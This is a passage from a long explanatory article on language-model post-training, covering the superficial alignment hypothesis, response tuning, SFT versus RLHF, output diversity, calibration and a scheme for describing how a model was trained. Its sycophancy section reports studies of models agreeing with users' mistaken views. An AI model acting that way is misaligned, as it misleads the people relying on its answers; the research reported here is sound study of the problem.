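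$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $w$ depends only on the response, so everything the new model knows about the link between $x$ and $y$ comes from the base model. This is the same form as the optimal model under a KL penalty, with $w(y)$ in place of $e^{r/\beta}$. A reward that ignored the question and simply favoured text resembling an answer would have the same effect. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward lead of only 0.18 would correspond to a factor of 10,000.

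The calculation depends on two assumptions. First, training on an empty instruction must raise the probabilities of answers by about the same factor when an instruction is present. This isn't guaranteed, but the success of response tuning is the evidence for it. Second, the base model must rank the right answer above unrelated ones. If the recipe and the unrelated answer swapped places in the table, the same multiplication would give the unrelated answer a probability of 0.92.

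Hewitt and colleagues tested the ranking directly. They took random pairs of examples from Alpaca's training data and measured how often a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other instruction's response. Chance would give 50%. Base Llama-2-7B did this 80.4% of the time, and the LIMA-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Finetuning made the models much better at responding to instructions but no better at matching responses to instructions.

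The test probably understates how well both models do this, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses, which fall with each extra token. Suppose a model gives each token of a suitable 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, and each token of an unsuitable 20-token answer only 0.1. The long answer then has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ and the short one $10^{-20}$, so the test ranks the unsuitable answer higher. Such errors would affect both models and could hide a modest improvement from finetuning. The base model still scores far above chance, as the explanation requires.

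### Poems, chess and three rules

If good answers are all a model needs, training it on answers that are wrong for most requests should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by finetuning models on narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title or a Python snippet from a short description, with 374 to 1,000 examples per task. They then compared these models head-to-head with the same LIMA-tuned models on general requests.

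| Change to the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python snippets only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | Not reported |

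When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems gave an ordinary prose explanation. The recipe-trained model wrote a hyphenated list like those in its training recipes, but listed states and the origins of their names. The narrow training affected answers most when a request resembled the training data. The maths-trained model used its special notation for word problems, but on most other requests the only trace of its training was that it ended its answer with four hash signs and a number.

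Chess was the exception. A model finetuned on games between players with given ratings answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves, so the model learned to start that way with great confidence. The failure serves as a control, showing that finetuning on just any data in a chat format isn't enough.

The reweighting explanation fits these results less well than it fits response tuning, because a factor that favours poems would not favour a list of state names. But the narrow datasets pair requests with fitting responses, so a model could have learned from poems alone that the text after the marker should fulfil the request, and applied this elsewhere. The base model would still have to encode what fulfilling other kinds of request looks like, but finetuning would have taught it something about the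 link between requests and responses.

The experiment with hand-written rules removes this possibility, because it involves no training. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a small number of changed tokens need not be a simple change. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and knowing which of the other 5% to change could still take great skill. So they tried to write the change down. At each step they multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those of a program with three rules:

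- The longer the response, the more probable it is to end. After 100 tokens, the rule raises the weight of the stop token by a factor of about 400.
- Fifteen tokens always get the same adjustment. The rule cuts the weight of "I" to less than a hundredth, because the base model often used it to begin a mistaken refusal, and it raises the weights of the exclamation mark and of tokens used for lists and headings.
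- Any token that has already appeared has its weight cut by more than three quarters.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model. Without the ending rule it won 10.4%, without the repetition rule 14.3%, and without the fixed adjustments 16.3%. None of the rules contains any knowledge about kickball or US states, yet the combined model could explain kickball to a beginner. It did worse on the states, describing the country's geography and settlement instead of the names.

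The paper describes the repetition rule as covering the response so far. In the published code, the penalty appears to start at the user's message, so it would also discourage the model from repeating the question. That is sensible for a base model, but it means the rules may depend partly on the instruction.

### A weak baseline and a lenient judge

Part of the jump from 2.4% to 24.4% reflects how poorly the base model performed under the test conditions, rather than a new ability. Hewitt and colleagues gave it a chat format and always took its most probable token, with nothing to prevent repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that such settings matter a great deal for base models. With a repetition penalty and no randomness, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench with no examples in its prompt, and 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version scored about the same under every setting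 they tried.

Mistral is a different model and MT-Bench is a different test, so this doesn't show what Llama-2-7B would have scored. It does suggest that part of the three rules' effect is ordinary control of repetition and length. The weak baseline makes the rules less remarkable, but it also makes the underlying claim more plausible, because a base model that answers tolerably with better settings must already have linked requests to answers.

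A win rate also exaggerates differences between models. A model whose answers are always slightly worse than another's can lose nearly every comparison and still give usable answers. But a 24% win rate still means losing about three out of four comparisons to a modest baseline, a 7-billion-parameter model finetuned on about a thousand examples.

The judge is a language model and can mistake style for quality. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) finetuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses, using the judging prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA model 84.4% of the time and the maths model 0.24%. The judge did favour the more accurate model on questions that need several steps of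 factual reasoning, so the problem depends on the task.

AlpacaEval's correction for length doesn't remove a preference for conversational prose, so some of the response-tuned model's 43.3% could reflect answers that only sound right. Human judgements offer some reassurance for everyday requests. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers on 78% of comparisons, nearly as often as crowd workers agreed with one another (82%). But crowd workers can miss factual errors too, as the studies of ChatGPT imitation found.

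Hewitt and colleagues found the rules by trial and error, adjusting them on a set of 56 requests, some written by GPT-4, and looking at what the base model did wrong. They also used a model's judgements on that set to choose how long to train the other models. This was legitimate because they kept the test set separate, but people who knew what they wanted had to search for the rules. The experiment therefore shows that a simple change can work, though an arbitrary one might not.

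### What larger amounts of data add

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that LIMA and URIAL show superficial methods working to a certain degree but don't establish how much of alignment is superficial. Post-training may do more than make answers acceptable, even if little or no finetuning is enough for that.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the stronger reading of the hypothesis, in which a few examples bring a model to its best performance. They finetuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following, and scored them on benchmarks with checkable answers. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

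$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. Gains of this kind require more and more data, but they do not stop after the first thousand examples.

GPT-4o also classified the errors on maths and multi-step questions. The training answers broke each problem into smaller questions, and 100 examples were enough for the models to copy that format. Reasoning errors, however, kept falling as the data increased, so the 100-example model's neat layout might mislead a reader into thinking it had learned the task.

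This is good evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is always enough. It is weaker evidence that finetuning creates new reasoning ability, and Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively. One of their results fits this explanation. They wrote 100 questions about events after Llama-3-8B's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% correctly, and after finetuning on multi-step questions that contained nothing about those events, it answered 32% correctly. The finetuning can't have supplied the facts, so it must have helped the model use what it knew or guess better.

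The results for instruction following were also less regular than those for maths and code. The dispute is partly about which tasks to judge by. Zhou and colleagues tested open-ended requests, where format matters a lot, while Raghavendra and colleagues found their clearest gains on problems where format matters much less.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides were using terms like "knowledge" and "capabilities" without defining them. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

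$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{program } P \text{, using } \theta \text{, scores at least } \delta\}.$$

The program contains whatever the adaptation needs, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, but the model itself doesn't count toward the program's length. URIAL's prompt would take about four kilobytes as plain text, and LIMA's 750,000 tokens about three megabytes, assuming four characters per token. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program without a model need only a short one with it.

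They estimated these lengths for maths, translation and instruction following with SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. But a pretrained model could need megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level.

On this account, a little data helps a lot and more data still helps, so LIMA and its critics can both be right. Post-training also makes performance that was possible but hard to reach easy to reach. The long programs are less certain than the short ones, because nobody can compute the true minimum. Every measured length is an upper limit, and an undiscovered shorter program might do as well.

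*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) gives a more direct comparison by testing a single skill, keeping track of things in a story. Instruction tuning improved OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 percentage points on open-ended questions about the story. It did not improve their scores on an implicit measure of the same skill, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. For this skill, finetuning taught the models to express in answers what they could already do.

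### Instruction data in the base model

All these experiments depend on the assumption that the base model had no earlier instruction tuning. If its developers had mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining data, a thousand further examples might only bring out behavior it had already learned, and the success of response tuning would be much less surprising.

For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the work on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. The results were close to those for Llama-2-7B. The response-tuned OLMo won 43.7% of comparisons with the fully instruction-tuned version, about the same as for Llama. If OLMo had lacked the link between instructions and responses, this win rate should have been much lower, because full instruction tuning could have taught the link and response tuning could not.

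OLMo is an imperfect test because its developers could vouch only for the data they had included on purpose. GPT-3 predates the instruction-tuning collections of 2021, so its pretraining data can't have included them. It still learned from labelers' demonstrations to carry out a wide range of requests, though OpenAI used about 13 times as many examples as LIMA.

GPT-3's corpus, like any large collection of web text, did contain questions and answers that people had written for one another. These don't count against the explanation, because the model probably learned the link between instructions and responses from them. When someone on a forum asks how to descale a kettle and someone else explains, the thread contains an instruction and its response. LIMA took most of its examples from sites of this kind. The objection applies only to data that developers prepared to make the model follow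 instructions.

Such data has become common. Hewitt and colleagues cite a paper on a related problem, *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). If one base model was trained on a type of task in pretraining and another wasn't, we can't use their scores on that task to compare what they learned from ordinary text. Similarly, a newer base model may need less finetuning to follow instructions than an older one because its pretraining already included instruction data.

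Developers often add instruction data during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture. OctoThinker, a 2025 mid-training project, made it 1% of the mixture. In a stage of 10 billion tokens, that would come to 100 million tokens, more than 130 times the size of LIMA. *FineInstructions*, which makes instruction pairs from existing documents, would remove the boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning, because a model pretrained on such pairs would practise answering requests from the beginning.

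Results from recent base models are therefore hard to interpret. Vergara-Browne and colleagues showed that short programs are enough to adapt model families released in 2025, when instruction data in late pretraining was common. Instruction data in the models' training mixtures could be part of the reason the programs are so short. It could also have contributed to the good score that Zhao and colleagues got from an unprompted Mistral model.

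### What remains of the claim, and of the word "base"

The evidence best supports a narrower version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which pretraining on ordinary text gives a model a usable link between common requests and suitable answers, and light finetuning can make answering its default. Response tuning and the ranking test support this most directly, and the OLMo results make it unlikely that deliberate instruction data explains the whole effect. The evidence covers mostly short, single-turn requests to models with about 7 billion parameters. It doesn't extend to long conversations, difficult reasoning or strict constraints, where more data keeps helping.

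Hewitt and colleagues warn that a model finetuned for one job, such as writing poems, may answer any other request as a general assistant would, so its developers should test it as if they were releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

The term "base model" refers to the point in training at which a developer saved the model. It used to be a fair guide to the model's training data too, but for many recent models it no longer is. If someone finetunes a 2026 base model on a thousand examples and it follows instructions, they have learned that the finetuning was enough for that model. To conclude that ordinary text supplied the rest, they would also need a list of the pretraining and mid-training data, which few developers publish.

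## What each kind of training changes beyond instruction following

Two models can both follow instructions and still differ in how varied their answers are, how readily they agree with a mistaken user and how well they handle unfamiliar requests. Researchers have attributed each of these differences to RLHF. The best way to check is to train copies of one base model in different ways, because otherwise a difference between base models can look like an effect of post-training, as it could have when janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci.

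### Copying answers and rewarding attempts

SFT and reward training can push the same response in opposite directions. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B are equally good and C is bad. The SFT data contains A and B equally often, while the reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for C. If the model has one adjustable score for each response and converts the scores into probabilities, the first step of training changes the score of response $i$ in proportion to

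$$\text{SFT: } \; q_i - p_i \qquad\qquad \text{Reward: } \; p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's current probability, $q_i$ is its share of the SFT data, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the model's average reward, which is 0.9 in this example.

| Response | Current probability | Push from SFT | Push from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.6 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| B (good) | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
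| C (bad) | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

SFT moves the model towards the even split between A and B in its data, so it makes A less likely and B more likely. It makes C less likely only because C is missing from the data, and it would do the same to a good response that was missing. Training on the reward makes C less likely because C scored badly. It also raises A's probability twice as fast as B's, although both earn the same reward, because the model writes A twice as often, so A's lead over B grows.

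SFT can also teach a response that the model would almost never write. If B's probability were one in a million, the SFT push would be almost 0.5, while the push from the reward would be almost zero.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective of maximising average reward itself causes outputs to collapse onto a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. At the exact optimum derived for InstructGPT, A and B would keep their original ratio of two to one, but real training may stop far from that optimum. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which removes the advantage that already common outcomes have.

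### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT and RLHF on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It also tests best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. This method uses the same human judgements as RLHF but leaves the SFT model unchanged.

For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on three sets of requests: one that resembled the training data, the more varied AlpacaEval set, and one with multi-step instructions whose steps often built on one another. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer.

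RLHF beat SFT on every test set. But the performance of all three methods fell by about the same amount when they were tested on news instead of Reddit posts, and also when they were tested on AlpacaEval instead of familiar requests. RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions, which were the hardest test, so the evidence that RLHF copes better with a change in inputs comes mainly from there.

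The summarisation results also show that the losses on news came mostly from the SFT model's writing. Best-of-16 fell by the same amount as SFT when tested on news, and it should have fallen further if the reward model had also become much worse. The reward model predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries, where people agree with one another less.

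The SFT model in the instruction-following comparison learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, so it was already imitating an RLHF model. The comparison therefore measures what new human judgements added to that imitation.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, based on tasks with no human judges. In one, a model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers, improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues also found that some SFT was needed first so that the model would answer in a form the program could check.

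*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) objects that the SFT data always used the same instructions. If the rule never changes during training, a model can ignore the sentence stating it and still predict every training answer. When the researchers varied the instructions in the SFT data, the model coped well with new versions of them, so the claim that "SFT memorises" is about the data as well as the method. This fits the early instruction-tuning results, where training on more kinds of task improved performance on unseen ones.

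### Reinforcement learning on SFT data

Comparisons of SFT with RLHF usually change two things at once, since RLHF adds both a new objective and new human judgements. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, changed the objective and kept the source. They took ordinary SFT examples and had the base model write eight responses to each prompt. The reward was the similarity between each response and the reference answer from the dataset:

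$$r(y) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}.$$

The model $E$ converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is close to 1 when the response $y$ and the reference $y^*$ mean nearly the same thing, even if they share few words. SFT instead trains the language model to predict the exact words of the reference. Neither method uses human judgments of the responses.

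Trained on 100,000 examples from the INFINITY dataset, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 won 26.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons after RLSR and 21.0% after SFT. SFT followed by RLSR raised the figure to 30.7%. Some of the benefit that people credit to RLHF may therefore come from training a model on its own attempts.

RLSR beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 other benchmarks, depending on the base model and dataset. The following scores are for the same Qwen model with the other dataset, TULU, and the smaller of two embedding models.

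| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.4 | 48.9 | 53.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 63.8 | 61.0 | 66.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 65.2 | 56.7 |

RLSR's advantage here comes largely from preserving the base model's abilities. SFT lowered four of the five scores, while RLSR mostly kept them near their starting values. Only SFT improved the HumanEval score.

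Wang and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, ten times higher for SFT than for RLSR on the Qwen models and 30 times higher on Llama, and they gave RLSR a small KL penalty. SFT with gentler settings might have done less damage, so the difference in benchmark scores may partly reflect these settings rather than the training objective.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also tests what a model gains from its own attempts, by comparing SFT with on-policy distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher's probabilities for each token provide the training signal. The SFT models started reinforcement learning slightly ahead on average but stopped improving by step 100, while the distilled models were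 still improving at step 260. Both groups started with similar randomness in their token choices, so a loss of randomness during SFT doesn't explain the gap.

### Output diversity under SFT and RLHF

The clearest drawback of RLHF that Kirk and colleagues found was a loss of variety. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and used three measures of variety: the number of distinct word sequences, the average distance between the summaries' embeddings, and how often one summary contradicted or implied another. RLHF's summaries of a given post were much less varied than SFT's by the first two measures, but not meaningfully different by the third.

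Kirk and colleagues also took one summary from each of many different posts, to see whether RLHF made a model write in the same way about everything. RLHF's summaries were slightly more alike than SFT's. janus had described this effect before, but Kirk and colleagues found it in a model they had trained themselves. Best-of-16's summaries were at least as varied as SFT's on the first two measures, although it used the same reward model as RLHF, so the human judgements alone can't explain RLHF's loss of variety.

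Best-of-$N$ sampling also has a limit on how far it can move from the original model. If no two responses have the same score, its KL divergence from that model is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 1.83 nats for 16 samples. PPO has no such fixed limit and can continue to move towards the responses the reward model favours.

RLHF reduces variety, although Conjecture suggested in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that the KL penalty might preserve it. Conjecture supported this with a proof that a small KL divergence limits the change in entropy, but conceded that the limit might be too loose to matter. When Kirk and colleagues tested the idea in practice by strengthening the penalty, the summaries got worse, as expected, and also became less varied.

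The commenter who objected to Conjecture's measure of variety suggested comparing embeddings of whole completions instead. Conjecture's researcher had already tried that and given up, because the embeddings of similar completions were far apart. Kirk and colleagues used measures that earlier work had checked against people's judgements of variety.

Their diversity result, however, covers only summaries. In early tests on the instruction-following models, they found no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models write longer ones.

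### Diversity and accuracy at each stage of Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers published the model after every stage of training, so researchers can follow one base model through several kinds of post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the output diversity of 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks.

The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much the average distance between embeddings changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance.

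| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's drop in diversity came from SFT, which used about 2.3 million responses from only two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers then made the Instruct version by giving the finetuned Think model a second round of SFT, with the same loss function but responses from more sources, and this restored some of the lost diversity.

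DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to how much diversity remained after SFT, since Think had little left. Researchers who studied only one of the models might therefore blame DPO if they chose Instruct, or SFT if they chose Think. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study of this kind, in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

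RL-Zero, which also had no KL penalty, is evidence against the view that reward training always makes a model repetitive. But it changed the model's behaviour much less, as its scores show.

| | Base | RL-Zero | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one attempt | 56% | 50–61% | 93% | 80% |
| Stories preferred to the base model's | Not applicable | About 50% | Over 97% | Over 97% |

SFT accounts for almost all of Think's gain in school maths. After SFT, Think already solved 92% of GSM8K problems, one percentage point below its final score. *Olmo 3* reports gains for Think at every stage, so later training evidently helped more on other tasks. On IFEval, Think met the constraints 79% of the time, compared with 49% for RL-Zero.

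One such task, from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), measured whether Olmo 3 could tell a coherent description of a source's methods from an incoherent one, and whether fabricated statistics swayed it. A score of zero means the model drew no distinction.

| After | Methods | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.06 |

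DPO slightly lowered the score for methods, and reinforcement learning raised it well above its post-SFT level. No stage did much to reduce fabricated statistics. That weakness was already present after SFT, so preference training did not introduce it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found something similar when it tested how Olmo 3 chooses between gambles. The Think and Instruct versions chose differently, and the difference appeared to begin at the SFT stage.

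### When less variety is an improvement

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes. If a base model answers a sum with 56, 54, 63 and 58, and a finetuned model answers 56 four times, the lost variety was mostly error. To separate this effect from other losses of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only.

Excluding wrong answers left less than 10% of the drop in variety on HumanEval, 57–64% in maths and 83% on IFEval. So the models became repetitive on IFEval even when many different responses would have met the constraints. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* likewise proposes counting only the variety among responses that are good enough to use. Karouzos and colleagues summarise its result as showing that preference-tuned models can be more varied than others by that standard.

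The remaining loss reduces the benefit of asking for several attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% vs. 98.2%). On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered every model's score because the answers tended to agree on the misconception.

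After post-training, the models' stories became more varied in wording but more alike in content. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Turning off Think's written reasoning lowered its accuracy, by 18% on GSM8K, but did not restore its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the model's weights rather than the reasoning format. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0, so they may have understated how varied the base model's outputs are in normal use.

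### Familiar answers and repeated training data

The people or models that judge responses can also reduce variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that annotators have a "typicality bias", a systematic preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the same finding as a preference for responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct responses.

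The formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows why a small bias could matter. Suppose the reward is a response's quality plus $\alpha$ times the log of its probability under the base model, and reinforcement learning starts from that base model. The best model is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\text{quality}(y)/\beta}.$$

If two responses are equally good and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so a response that was twice as likely as the other becomes four times as likely. With a penalty as weak as InstructGPT's, a bias of only 0.02 produces this effect. Estimating annotators' preferences more accurately would not remove it, because the bias is part of those preferences.

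Zhang and colleagues recover some of the variety by asking a model to write out several possible responses with their probabilities. This works because a model can often describe a range of answers that it would not produce by itself. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice between options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favoured option was over a million times as likely as the next (a gap of more than 14 nats). Doubling the temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely, which may explain why janus could not restore the variety in text-davinci-002 by raising the temperature.

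Some habits come directly from the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who investigated why an open model often wrote stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of reward.

Finetuning does not always narrow a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that outputs can be more varied than the human texts they are supposed to resemble, depending on the model and dataset.

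### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is right. It seems an obvious product of human feedback, because people like to be agreed with, so it is a good test of how to attribute a trait to a kind of training.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found evidence for this explanation in comparisons Anthropic had collected from people. A response's agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. But only some forms of sycophancy increased as an assistant went through reinforcement learning, and the assistant was already sycophantic at the start.

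Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, compared Google's PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM was more sycophantic, and human feedback can't be the explanation because Google had finetuned it only by imitation. More likely, instruction tuning teaches a model to use everything in the prompt, and few of the training examples include a user's opinion that the model should disregard. The researchers reduced the sycophancy with additional SFT on examples where a claim's truth was independent of the user's opinion of it.

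Both studies can be right, because human preferences favor agreement and instruction tuning already produces some of it before RLHF. Finding that a chatbot flatters its users is therefore not evidence that its developers used RLHF. Measuring RLHF's contribution requires testing the same model before and after that stage.

### Calibration and length

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, pretrained models are often well calibrated, but RLHF models may not be, because RLHF shifts probability towards the more likely answers.

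The objective alone can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, these figures match each answer's chance of being right, and each answer's reward equals that chance. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, A's reward lead of 0.2 multiplies its odds against B by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The model that maximizes the objective then gives A almost 99% of the time. It is right more often than before, but its probabilities no longer match each answer's chance of being right. A reward computed by a program would have the same effect.

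Conjecture's post adds that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed a loss of calibration. However, OpenAI compared the pretrained model with the finished one, which had been through more than reinforcement learning.

Whether answers get longer depends more on what the judges like. Human and AI feedback both lengthened responses in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and Humpback learned to write long answers from its SFT examples alone. Preference training can also shorten answers. The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct adjusted the lengths in their DPO data to encourage concise responses, and say the model stayed brief through the reinforcement learning that followed.

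### Effects of the objective, the judge and the data

The same trait often has more than one possible cause, and the causes call for different remedies.

| Trait | Objective | Judge | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers to unfamiliar requests | Training on the model's own attempts probably helps | The judge must stay accurate on new inputs | Varied instructions help SFT too |
| Less varied answers | Average reward favours responses that are already common | Annotators prefer familiar text | Few teachers, or repeated stories |
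| Sycophancy | No separate effect established | People often prefer agreement | Instruction data rarely includes opinions to disregard |
| Poor calibration | Reward concentrates probability on the best guess | Not separated in these comparisons | Not separated in these comparisons |
| Longer answers | No separate effect established | Many judges favour length | Models imitate long examples |

The evidence is strongest for the effects of data, because several experiments changed the data while keeping the loss function the same. The evidence for the effects of the objective is weaker. RLSR comes closest to isolating the objective, but its learning rates were unequal, and Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept their diversity but learned much less than the others. Lee and colleagues' comparison suggests that replacing human judges with a model makes little difference to overall quality. A similar test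 for sycophancy or diversity would need to change only the judge and keep the base model, prompts and optimiser the same.

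## How to classify a model by the way it was trained

Researchers comparing two kinds of training need to know how developers trained each model, and a model's label rarely gives enough information. Developers may have trained a "base" model on instruction data, and people use "RLHF" for procedures that lack human judges or reinforcement learning. "Instruct" and "aligned" describe how a model behaves, and several kinds of training might produce that behavior.

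Developers use the labels "instruct" and "chat" inconsistently. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) define an instruct model as a base model finetuned on examples of conversation, and a chat model as an instruct model finetuned further to be helpful and avoid harmful subjects. But they warn that developers sometimes advertise a safety-tuned model as "instruct", or one with only instruction tuning as "chat", so they recommend checking each model individually.

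### A description with four entries

Four entries can replace the single label:

- **Demonstrations:** who or what wrote the responses that the model learned to imitate.
- **Judgements:** who or what compared, rated or checked responses for use in training.
- **Optimiser:** the method that changed the model's weights, such as SFT, DPO or PPO.
- **Lineage:** the earlier models that the model started from, imitated or learned from as judges.

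| Model | Demonstrations | Judgements | Optimiser | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | People, through existing datasets | None | SFT | T5 |
| text-davinci-002 | People and earlier OpenAI models | People, who rated the model-written samples | SFT | code-davinci-002; unnamed models that wrote samples |
| text-davinci-003 | Not published in detail | People, through a reward model | PPO | text-davinci-002 or code-davinci-002 |
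| GPT-3 with Self-Instruct | GPT-3, prompted with 175 human-written tasks | None | SFT | GPT-3 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, prompted with the same 175 tasks | None | SFT | LLaMA 7B; text-davinci-003 |
| Zephyr | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | SFT, then DPO | Mistral 7B; GPT-3.5; GPT-4; models that wrote the rated responses |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Mainly a helpful RLHF model | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | SFT, then reinforcement learning | An Anthropic base model; the RLHF model; the judge |
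| Olmo 3 Think | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Models and programs | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | Olmo 3's base model; its teachers and judges |

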